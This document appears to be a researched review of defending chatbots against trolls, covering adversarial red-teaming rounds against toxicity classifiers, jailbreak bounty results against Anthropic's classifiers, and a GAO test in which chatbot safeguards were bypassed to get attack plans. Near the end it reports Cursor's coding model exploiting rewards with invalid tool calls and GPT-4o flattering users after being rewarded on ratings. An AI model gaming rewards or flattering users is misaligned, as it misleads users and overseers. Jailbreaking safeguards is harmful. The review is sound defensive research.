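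Removing toxic authors left less training data than removing toxic exchanges, and that data was also less clean. A safety classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies from a chatbot trained on uncleaned data, 11.1% when toxic authors had been removed and 5.8% when toxic exchanges had been removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that toxic authors exist, but that many otherwise harmless people sometimes write toxic messages too. That agrees with the 2017 experiment in which a frustrating quiz made ordinary people behave worse.

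The choice of threshold explains much of the result, however. Authors could have up to 12% of their posts flagged and still stay in the data, so many toxic messages were bound to remain, and nobody tested removing those messages as well. The threshold was also strict enough to remove fairly ordinary people, since a similar classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies in a Reddit sample. A higher threshold would have kept more authors but also more toxic messages. The difference between the methods nearly disappeared after the chatbots were trained further on politer conversations, when the classifier flagged 6.4% of replies with author removal and 6.8% with message removal.

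There is little reason, then, to remove all of an author's messages when cleaning a fixed dataset. Forum moderation is different because a person who has trolled repeatedly will probably post again, and a ban can prevent those posts.

### What carries over to chatbots

The operator of a private chatbot lacks most of the evidence that these detectors use. No other reader votes on a message, reports it or accuses its author of trolling, and usually no moderator has banned enough people to provide labels. The average AUC of Cheng and colleagues' model fell from 0.82 to 0.71 when it had only the posts and the users' activity. Even 0.71 is optimistic for a private chat, which has no threads to dominate and no other users to vote for. A detector trained on forum data would probably lose further accuracy on a chatbot, since Cheng and colleagues' model lost accuracy when moved from one news site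 to another.

The amount of user history available depends on the service. Someone tracing a parcel may use a delivery company's assistant only once, while a person with an account on a general assistant may leave months of conversations. Even one long chat can contain the five to ten messages that were enough to predict bans on news sites, but because those messages would all come from one sitting, a bad mood could be mistaken for a habit.

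The share of a user's posts that moderators deleted was the best single predictor of a ban, with an AUC of 0.73. A chatbot operator could use its own records instead, such as how often the safety classifier flags each user. These flags would miss trolls who stay polite, and they would count frustrated customers as trolls unless the operator took account of what the bot had just done wrong. For chatbots that learn from feedback, the labels users give are further evidence, which Ju and colleagues use to score each user.

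Chatbots that reply in public are closer to forums than private ones are. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok on X between March and October 2025, along with likes, replies and the users' follower counts. They checked Grok's replies with an ordinary toxicity classifier. Such classifiers handle provocation and sarcasm badly, so they had Google's Gemini model judge the conversations for these. They justify this with earlier studies in which large models agreed closely with human annotators about social situations. A language model used this way doesn't need bans or votes to learn from, so it is more promising for chatbots than most forum detectors.

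Even this large collection holds fewer than five posts per user, counting Grok's own, so user-level detection would have little data on most people. Public reactions may also be unreliable evidence. On a news site, downvotes and reports often help identify trolls. When people bait a chatbot for an audience, as they did with Tay, the audience may reward whoever gets the most offensive reply. A detector that treats likes as a sign of good behaviour would then misclassify those users.

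## Whether a filter trained on attacks withstands new ones

If the argument for attack-trained filters is right, a classifier trained on one set of attacks should do better against the next set. Dinan and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a procedure they called "build it, break it, fix it".

### Three rounds of attack and repair

The researchers started with their BERT classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, and paid workers to write offensive messages that it would mark safe. Half the time the task suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied. Workers could score up to five points, which had no cash value. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful attacks, they trained a new version of the classifier on the attacks and the Wikipedia comments. They ran this cycle three times, adding each round's attacks to the earlier ones.

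From the second round on, an attack counted only if both the original classifier and the newest version marked it safe. The workers did worse in every round:

| Round | Classifiers to beat | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | Original and first retrained version | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | Original and second retrained version | 1.60 | 18.3% |

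The workers had to beat two classifiers at once, but that explains almost none of this decline, since fewer than 1% of the messages got past the newest version and failed only against the original. These scores are the experiment's best evidence about new attacks, because the workers wrote their messages after the retraining. But nobody attacked a classifier retrained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data alone.

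Dinan and colleagues did make that comparison on stored attacks. They had workers write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and trained other versions on those. For the test, they held back 100 attacks from each round and mixed in nine harmless messages for every attack. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Training data besides Wikipedia comments | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | All attacks |
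|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Attacks from rounds 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 | 55.5 |
| Attacks from rounds 1 to 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 67.6 |

The zeros result from the test's design. It included only messages that had got past the original classifier, so that classifier was bound to miss every attack. For the same reason, the first retrained version scores zero on round 2 and the second scores zero on round 3. These zeros don't mean that retraining failed, because the first retrained version stopped more than two-thirds of what workers tried in round 2, and the collection includes only the messages that got through.

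The final version scored 67.6%, well above the 41.8% for the classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages. It caught 86 of the 100 test attacks from round 1, 59 from round 2 and 50 from round 3, while the other classifier caught 58, 20 and 8. However, it lost about four points on ordinary offensive messages. The test also favored it, because its training data included 800 attacks from each of the same three rounds. The 67.6% therefore measures how well it learned familiar kinds of attack, and it still missed half of those from round 3.

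Retraining may also undo earlier progress. The first retrained version caught 22 of the 100 test attacks from round 3, all of which its successor had marked safe. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since two separately trained classifiers will make somewhat different mistakes.

As the classifiers improved, the workers changed how they wrote. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of the attacks in round 3, which fits earlier findings that classifiers handle negation badly. In samples of 100 messages each, the round 1 attacks included less bullying than the ordinary messages (28 compared with 60) and more messages aimed at legally protected groups (25 compared with 16).

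### Insults that depend on the conversation

The final classifier faced new attacks only once, in a fourth round with different rules. Workers saw part of a friendly conversation between two people and had to continue it with an offensive reply that the classifier would mark as safe. Their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5.

The classifier read only the reply, while the workers could rely on everything said before it. They could belittle a person's job or intelligence in a few harmless-looking words, and their messages were about a fifth shorter than in round 3. Three rounds of repair had not prepared the classifier for this. It still did better than the original, against which workers had scored 4.56, but it lost much of its protection once attackers could do something new.

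The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies and trained new classifiers on them, with and without the earlier conversation. The conversation helped the best classifier most, adding 7.4 points to its F1. That classifier marked which words belonged to the reply and which came before it. Without those markings, a BERT classifier gained only 3.7 points. A much simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of individual words, fell from 37.1% to 23.6% when given the conversation, because it could not separate the insult from the small talk around it.

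Training the classifier for conversations again seems to have weakened its protection against single-message attacks. When Xu and colleagues compared the 2019 classifiers a year later, the one trained for conversations had an F1 of 51.4% on these attacks, compared with 67.6% for its predecessor.

### Provoking the bot itself

In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of attack by having workers try to draw offensive replies from bots. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and nearly 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

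When a reply was unsafe, workers estimated how many people would object to it, from almost nobody to more than half the population. Three other workers then checked the labels. Offensive messages drew offensive replies about a third of the time, and inoffensive messages drew them 12.9% of the time. Developers who screen only users' messages would miss the offensive replies to inoffensive messages, even with a perfect filter.

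The new conversations were also a better test of whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. Xu and colleagues had trained an improved classifier on the Wikipedia comments and the 2019 messages, including the attacks. Its F1 was 80.4% on held-back attacks from 2019 but only 61.0% on the new conversations. A classifier more than twice as large did no better, at 60.7%. Training the larger classifier on the new conversations as well raised its score to 80.8%. It still reached 78.3% when given only the latest message, so most of the improvement came from training on the new kind of attack rather than from having more of the conversation as input.

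Next, the researchers put several classifiers around BlenderBot and tested each version on 180 of these conversations. They cut each conversation off before a reply, had every system write its own reply, and asked three judges to rate it.

| Filter around BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier for conversations | 78.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' classifier, trained on the 2019 attacks | 87.2% |
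| Xu and colleagues' classifier, also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% |

Adding a filter for sensitive topics raised the last figure to 96.6%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 180 conversations. A result of 94.4% means about ten unsafe replies and is consistent with a true rate between roughly 90% and 97%. The remaining unsafe replies included answers to polite questions that invited the bot to name a country it disliked or to imagine killing someone.

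The comparison also favours the last filter. Workers produced the 180 conversations by attacking six bots, two of which had earlier filters, so they could search for those filters' weaknesses. Nobody had attacked a bot with the last filter, so the 94.4% measures how it handled provocations aimed at other systems. A troll would adapt to the filter in use, as the workers of 2019 did.

Some evidence suggests that a filter still helps against live attacks. While the researchers were collecting conversations, workers who were free to adapt got offensive replies 29.4% of the time from plain BlenderBot and 9.9% of the time, about two-thirds less often, from BlenderBot with the filter that later scored 87.2%. The 2019 conversation classifier was less effective, and 22.4% of its bot's replies were offensive. Xu and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank bots, since the workers' skill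 varied and grew during the study.

### Building the filter into the chatbot

Xu and colleagues called their alternative to a separate filter "baked-in" safety. When the safety classifier flagged the last message or the reply in a training example, they replaced the reply with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. They then trained BlenderBot further on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples, in proportions they chose.

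Under provocation, 75.6% of the finished bot's replies were acceptable, a lower share than the separate filter achieved. A version whose classifier was also trained on a large set of machine-labelled conversations did slightly better, at 78.3%.

A bot trained this way from the beginning did worse, at 68.3%, despite excelling in an automatic test. In that test, a safety classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies to ordinary Reddit conversations, compared with 10% for plain BlenderBot, because the bot changed the subject in 97% of its replies. The workers' provocations often contained nothing that looked like the flagged Reddit messages, so they were less likely to make the bot change the subject. A low rate of offensive replies in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can withstand trolls.

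Softer methods did little under provocation. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller bot to write in a chosen style, but 60.0% of its replies were acceptable when it was told to be calm, compared with 62.2% with no instruction. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced the share of replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged from 10% to only 8–9%, because the bot could still produce offensive replies using permitted words.

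### Paid workers in place of trolls

These experiments can guide developers only if paid workers resemble the people who attack real chatbots. In some ways the workers are a harder test. Those in the 2019 study saw at once whether the classifier had flagged a message, and those in the 2020 study received advice on which approaches worked. Many trolls probably put in less effort. Someone who gives up when a chatbot responds to an obscenity by changing the subject would have scored badly in either study.

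These results may not apply to the most determined trolls. Dinan and colleagues' workers had two tries for each point, while a troll can spend an evening on one bot. The workers also had no reason to share what they found, whereas Tay's attackers spread its copying command on a forum. An average score of 1.6 out of 5 is reassuring if every attacker has to start from nothing. If attackers share their methods, the average matters less than how well the best attackers do, and Dinan and colleagues didn't report their best workers' scores.

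Xu and colleagues recruited all their annotators in the United States. Trolls in other countries may use slang, languages and political references that are not in the training data.

The workers in each round had the same instructions and goals, so their attacks are more alike than those of strangers on the internet. This makes held-back attacks from the same round an easy test, and scores fell whenever the researchers used a harder one. Attackers did better when they could use a conversation, and training on the 2019 attacks gave only partial protection against people who provoked a bot. In both cases, training on the new attacks recovered much of the loss. That supports retraining filters regularly, but it doesn't show that any filter will keep working without retraining.

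### Filters on current models

The classifiers of 2019 and 2020 had a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns) and guarded chatbots far weaker than today's, so their percentages are a poor guide to current products. More recent tests use stronger filters and more skilled attackers, but most concern dangerous information rather than offensive text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. A language model then writes harmful and harmless examples based on it. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and a model invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Software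 thus does much of the work that paid attackers did in 2019, so developers can respond quickly to a new kind of attack. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

The company offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten test questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give to count.

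That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for public use. A later version refused far less. When the researchers tested it on attacks that used techniques missing from its training data, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. This is a better test of new attacks than the one in 2019, but the same team chose the attacks and built the filter, and the attackers couldn't adapt.

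A public trial in February 2025 let attackers adapt. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that attackers got immediate feedback from an automatic grader, and that the company left the filter unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the filter. Anthropic later said the first generation had come close to preventing universal jailbreaks.

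A universal jailbreak is the right thing to worry about if the danger is a weapon, because making one takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

For a troll the arithmetic works the other way, since one offensive reply makes a screenshot. Suppose a filter lets through unsafe replies 5.6% of the time, as Xu and colleagues' best classifier did without the topic filter, and a troll makes 14 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is:

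1 − 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 0.55, or 55%

Real attempts aren't independent, and Xu and colleagues tested replies only at difficult points in conversations, so 55% is probably too high for one evening of baiting. But a troll can start another conversation. Anthropic's filters also look weaker by a troll's standard. In the private test, more than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question. In the public test, 339 people passed the first question, but only four passed the last.

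Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some further attacks on the first generation succeeded because the classifier for replies couldn't see the user's message. Their solution resembles how Dinan and colleagues handled insults in 2019, by judging a reply together with what came before it. Cunningham's team had people attack four systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

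| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading message and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production version starts with a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced that activity. The detector passes about one exchange in 18 to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The two make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

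The trend in the table is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Vulnerabilities didn't clearly take longer to find, either. The only one in the production version took 30 hours, while the third system's took 33 hours on average. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using substantial effort and automated tools, although none of its paid attackers had.

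Cunningham and colleagues also avoided one weakness of the earlier studies by comparing detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never entered the training data. The internal detector alone let through about 1.4% of these attacks, so it wasn't relying only on the habits of the attackers in its training data. However, the new attackers hadn't been trying to beat this particular detector.

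Developers of open guard models, which anyone can download and put around a chatbot, have begun to use constitutions too. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the usual practice is to sort examples into fixed categories such as violence or self-harm. Each category contains both harmful and legitimate requests, and the classifier has to learn the difference. HaloGuard's developers instead write down what falls on each side of each boundary before they generate any training data, including uses the filter should allow, such as journalism and support for victims. A precise boundary should help a filter recognise familiar harm in unfamiliar wording. Developers need to attack the model in a separate test to find out how well it does this against people who are trying to cross the boundary.

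### The Government Accountability Office's tests

Those results come mostly from a developer testing its own filters on one subject. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as finished products. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators asked two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards in all four responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past them every time using common techniques, and obtained a feasible plan from each product in less than 12 hours. The chatbots assembled existing information in hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

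According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators tested each product once and didn't reveal which one produced which result. Four successes in four attempts show that a determined person could defeat these safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed or which company's protection is best. All four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test.

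According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have given the same information. That is a reasonable objection to claims about how much danger the chatbots add, but it doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed. Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, added that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk and moderates differently. One product locked the investigators' account, but only after giving them the information.

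GAO and Anthropic tested different things, so their results don't conflict. Anthropic's published classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GAO asked about ordinary explosives and the electrical grid. A product can have a strong filter for one subject and much weaker protection for another. GAO also used well-known techniques, so the failures it found didn't require new attacks. Neither organisation tested whether people could provoke the chatbots into bigotry or abuse, as happened with Tay.

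## Whether a chatbot can learn from the public without learning from trolls

A filter that needs regular retraining needs a steady supply of new attacks, which a public chatbot's users provide for free. They also raise subjects that paid workers might never think of. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta let users mark each of the bot's messages with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anyone who chose thumbs down could give a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta planned to retrain the model on this feedback in large batches, so nothing a user typed could change the model immediately.

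Conversations with the public contained things that paid workers had not supplied. In a follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested BlenderBot 3's safety classifier on messages from the bot's public conversations, and its F1 was only 51.4%. After they trained it on other messages from those conversations, labelled by paid workers, its F1 was 98.4%. The first score is low partly because the old classifier had been running during the conversations, so any offensive reply that reached a user was one it had missed. Retraining also lowered the classifier's F1 on the attacks from 2019, from 86.2% to 78.7%.

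A safety classifier trained on insults that users have marked safe learns to let insults through. The developer may then use that classifier to filter the chatbot's replies or to choose what the chatbot learns next.

### Simulated helpers and trolls

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to measure this damage and compare remedies. They took messages with known correct labels from the 2019 "build it, break it, fix it" experiment and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Some messages were ordinary, and others were subtle ones that workers had written to fool a classifier. Half the users were helpers and the other half were trolls of a single type.

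| Type of user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and offensive | Correct |
| Standard troll | Ordinary, safe and offensive | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Subtle, safe and offensive | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and offensive | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and subtle, safe and offensive | All marked safe |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and subtle, safe and offensive | All marked unsafe |
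| Gaslight troll | Subtle and offensive only | All marked safe |

Each training set had 200 messages from about 20 users, because the task would have been too easy with more. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages and gave the offensive and safe ones equal weight, so a classifier that labels everything safe has an error rate of 50%.

The error rate was 31% with standard trolls, compared with 4% when every user was a helper. About 20 of the 200 training messages were offensive. If half the users reverse 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong, so 84 messages are marked unsafe but only 12 of those are offensive. The classifier could still learn something, because offensive messages made up 14% of those marked unsafe and 7% of those marked safe. When half of all labels were wrong, that difference disappeared and the classifier did no better than guessing.

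Most messages are harmless, so safe trolls mislabel only about one in ten. They still raised the error rate to 21%, probably because offensive examples are scarce and these trolls mislabel half of them.

### Dropping messages, users or both

Most of the remedies begin with cross-validation, in which models trained on some parts of the feedback predict the labels in the rest. Ju and colleagues tried several ways of using the disagreements between predictions and users' labels:

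- Drop every message whose label disagrees with the prediction, or keep the message and reverse its label.
- Drop everything a user has sent if too many of that user's labels disagree.
- Drop the worst users, then drop the suspect messages that remain.
- Give each message a soft score that combines its own trustworthiness with that of its author.

They also tried an older technique, soft bootstrapping, which needs no cross-validation. It trains the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and the classifier's current prediction, so a label counts for less when the classifier gives it a low probability.

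The formula for the soft score is:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(other messages by the same user)

f(x) is the probability that the cross-validation model assigns to the label the user chose. If a user marks a message safe and the model assigns a 30% chance that it is offensive, f(x) is 0.7. g is the average of f over the author's other messages. The system drops any message that scores below a threshold, and the developer tunes both the threshold and α, the weight on the message itself.

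Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. If the author's other messages average 0.2, the system drops the message that scored 0.7:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

If they average 0.9, it keeps the same message:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80

Under this formula, the user's record has no influence when α = 1. The paper's text gives α = 0 instead, which seems to be a mistake. Shuster and colleagues describe the score differently, as the message's own trustworthiness plus α times the sum for the user's other messages. In that version, the user's record does have no influence when α = 0.

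The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 31 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Reverse suspect labels | 6 | 23 | 20 | 11 | 18 | 17 | 29 |
| Drop suspect messages | 5 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| Drop suspect users | 6 | 23 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
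| Drop both | 5 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Soft score | 4 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Against standard trolls, dropping both users and messages cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% a developer could reach by knowing exactly which messages the trolls had mislabelled. This method was also the best, or tied for best, against every other type of troll except gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues conclude that taking the user into account is crucial.

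However, dropping suspect users did no better than dropping suspect messages against any type of troll, and usually did worse. Standard trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, so dropping these users also removes correct examples from the classifier's training data. Removing authors from Reddit data had a similar weakness. A user's record is most useful as a supplement to judging the messages.

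The methods also discard useful data. Against standard trolls, dropping both caught 83% of the mislabelled messages, but 46% of the messages it dropped had correct labels. This matters less when feedback is plentiful. When all the users were helpers, the same method raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

An even split between trolls and helpers is a severe test, because few developers would expect trolls to provide half their feedback. Fewer trolls would do less damage, so the gains from repairing it should be smaller. Ju and colleagues tested only one round of training. They did not find out whether mistakes would accumulate if a developer repeated the process with each new batch of feedback.

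### Why gaslight trolls defeat the remedies

No method beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls. Soft bootstrapping matched its 21% error rate, and the others made matters worse.

Cross-validation works only if the rest of the data can be used to detect a false label. The helpers in this test send only ordinary messages, so every subtle insult in the training set comes from a troll and is labelled "safe". A model trained on most of that data has no basis for flagging another one. The troll's record doesn't help either, since all of his messages look equally trustworthy. The soft score caught only 7% of the mislabelled messages.

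When gaslight trolls supply half of the 200 messages, the remedies do harm by dropping good data. The set then contains roughly 110 offensive messages, and only the ten or so from helpers are labelled correctly, so those ten look like the anomalies. When the researchers dropped suspect messages, 71% of the dropped messages had been labelled correctly. Losing even a few correct examples of offensive language from such a small set probably explains the higher error rate. The result for dropping suspect users is more puzzling. According to the published figures, everything that method removed was mislabelled, yet the classifier ended with an error rate of 38%.

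Ju and colleagues consider gaslight trolls realistic. These trolls resemble the polite forum troll, who never says anything that looks wrong in isolation. One way to expose them is to check public feedback with a model trained on labels the developer already trusts, provided those labels cover subtle insults.

### What BlenderBot 3 learned

Ju and colleagues tested the soft score on the 527 messages to BlenderBot 3 that workers had judged. Users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as marked safe and used the 2019 safety classifier to rate its trustworthiness. For several values of α, the soft score identified poor messages with better precision and recall than judging each message alone.

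The messages came from just 81 conversations, so each author's record consisted mostly of the rest of a single chat. The test supports using the surrounding messages as evidence, but nobody tested whether training a chatbot on the cleaned data improved the chatbot.

The 2023 follow-up trained a chatbot on feedback from the public, and its results suggest that trolls were a smaller problem than honest disagreement. Paid workers reviewed the replies and considered 46% of those that users had marked inappropriate to be good, along with 53% of those marked nonsensical. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Much of the feedback appeared genuine even in these conversations, where workers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those with no rating. In other conversations the figures were 92% and 85%, so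 likes from hostile users were still informative, though less so.

The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. They compared three versions:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public ratings after dropping suspect users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
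| Paid workers' ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |

Dropping suspect users gained little more than one percentage point, while paying for labels gained eight, although there were only about 23,000 paid ratings and 94,000 public ones. The comparison favours the paid ratings because other paid workers supplied the test answers, but the gap is large. Combining both kinds of rating gave 89.2%. Adding existing safety datasets, including the 2019 attacks, raised accuracy on safe and unsafe messages to 98.2%.

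How the researchers used the conversations also mattered. They started with a small version of BlenderBot 3, for which the reward model rated 83.3% of replies as good. Training it to imitate everything users had typed lowered that to 79.0%, probably because so much of it was poor or toxic. Training it directly on users' ratings gave 85.1%. The best approach was to have the reward model label all the bot's past replies, then train the bot to produce more good ones and fewer bad ones. Two rounds of this gave 94.5%, though the reward model that produced this score had also labelled the training data.

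Human judges confirmed the improvement in the full-sized model, rating 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%, and 0.4% as inappropriate, down from 1.3%. The researchers had discarded approved replies from users who sent unsafe messages, a version of user-level detection, but they did not measure how much this contributed to the improvement. The judges saw only conversations that began harmlessly, so the test provides little evidence about how the model responds to provocation.

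Learning from good and bad ratings improved the small model's conversation but not its resistance to trolls. In the most hostile conversations, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers addressed this with a method derived from the "baked-in" method of 2020. They trained the bot to change the subject in unsafe conversations, using a reply that mentioned the topic, and not to use that reply in safe ones. Its safety score in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.6%, with no loss on the reward model's measure of quality. A classifier assigned the safety score. The test used recorded conversations, so trolls couldn't adapt to the bot's new replies.

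BlenderBot 3 therefore did learn from the public, including hostile users, but its developers decided what it should learn. They used hostile conversations to find where the bot failed, and relied on paid workers and existing safety datasets to determine what counted as a failure.

### Having several users rate each message

Ju and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that helpers could police trolls, as Wikipedia's editors do. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposes a similar approach in which several users rate each message and a statistical method called latent class analysis infers the true label from the pattern of their ratings. The idea comes from essay marking, where some graders are stricter than others.

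The method uses only the users' labels, not the text of the messages. It assumes that the messages fall into two groups and that each user has a fixed probability of labeling a message "safe" for each group. It begins with rough guesses about which group each message belongs to, uses them to estimate every user's habits, uses those habits to reassign the messages, and repeats until the estimates settle. If two users always agree and another always contradicts them, all three are equally informative. The analysis can't identify which group is offensive, so Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe.

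A consistent liar is therefore as useful as a helper. Suppose five people rate a message, four of them trolls who reverse 95% of their labels and one a helper who is right 95% of the time. The trolls mark it safe and the helper marks it unsafe. A majority vote would accept it as safe. But once the analysis has learned everyone's habits, it can compare how likely that pattern is in each case:

If the message is offensive: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

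If the message is safe: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

Even if only one message in ten is offensive, this one almost certainly is.

Ilagan tested the method on 50 simulated users and 200 messages, with five ratings per message and about 20 per user. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. It did worse when the trolls were less consistent. When 90% of the users were trolls who labelled almost entirely at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

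Latent class analysis fails on random labels because they contain almost no information. A troll who picks at random 95% of the time is right on 52.5% of messages. If only five of the 50 users were helpers, all five raters would be such trolls for about 58% of the messages, and no analysis of their ratings could recover the answer. The method is therefore better suited to countering an organised campaign than a crowd of careless users.

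The assumption that most messages are safe is reasonable for a decent chatbot, but it might fail in a small batch of feedback. The method would then swap the two groups and get nearly every label wrong. It also requires at least twice as many messages as users, and it can't use labels from anyone who gives every message the same one. That would exclude gaslight trolls, but excluding too many people can make the analysis impossible. Ilagan didn't test gaslight trolls. Independent ratings might well expose them, because a message's label would no longer come only from its author.

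The practical objections are more serious. Each user has to rate five times as many messages as under Ju and colleagues' approach, and some of those messages come from other people's private conversations. Ilagan acknowledges both problems. He lacked the computing power to compare the two methods directly, so nobody knows which would do better on the same feedback.

### Public feedback in current products

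The large developers now collect far more public conversation than Meta did in 2022. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI confirms in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on conversations unless users opt out.

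In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users to choose whether their chats could help train Claude and improve its detectors for harmful content, and promised fewer false alarms as one benefit. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, nonetheless counts Anthropic among the companies that train on chats by default. When a user gives one of Claude's replies a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation. These policies state what companies may do with the data, but they don't explain how much weight a rating carries or how the companies screen out trolls.

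Some products learn much faster than BlenderBot 3 did. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the programming tool Cursor turn users' responses into rewards for their coding model and release a new version, after running it through a set of tests, as often as every five hours. The model has learned to exploit the rewards. At one stage, failed attempts to use a tool weren't penalized, so it made invalid attempts on tasks it was likely to get wrong. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss users who deliberately give false signals. Programmers at work have little reason to do this, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time to notice if someone does.

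The best-documented recent failure involved no trolls. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that several changes together caused the problem, and that this one probably made it worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. That preference may also explain why trials with a small number of users had gone well. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

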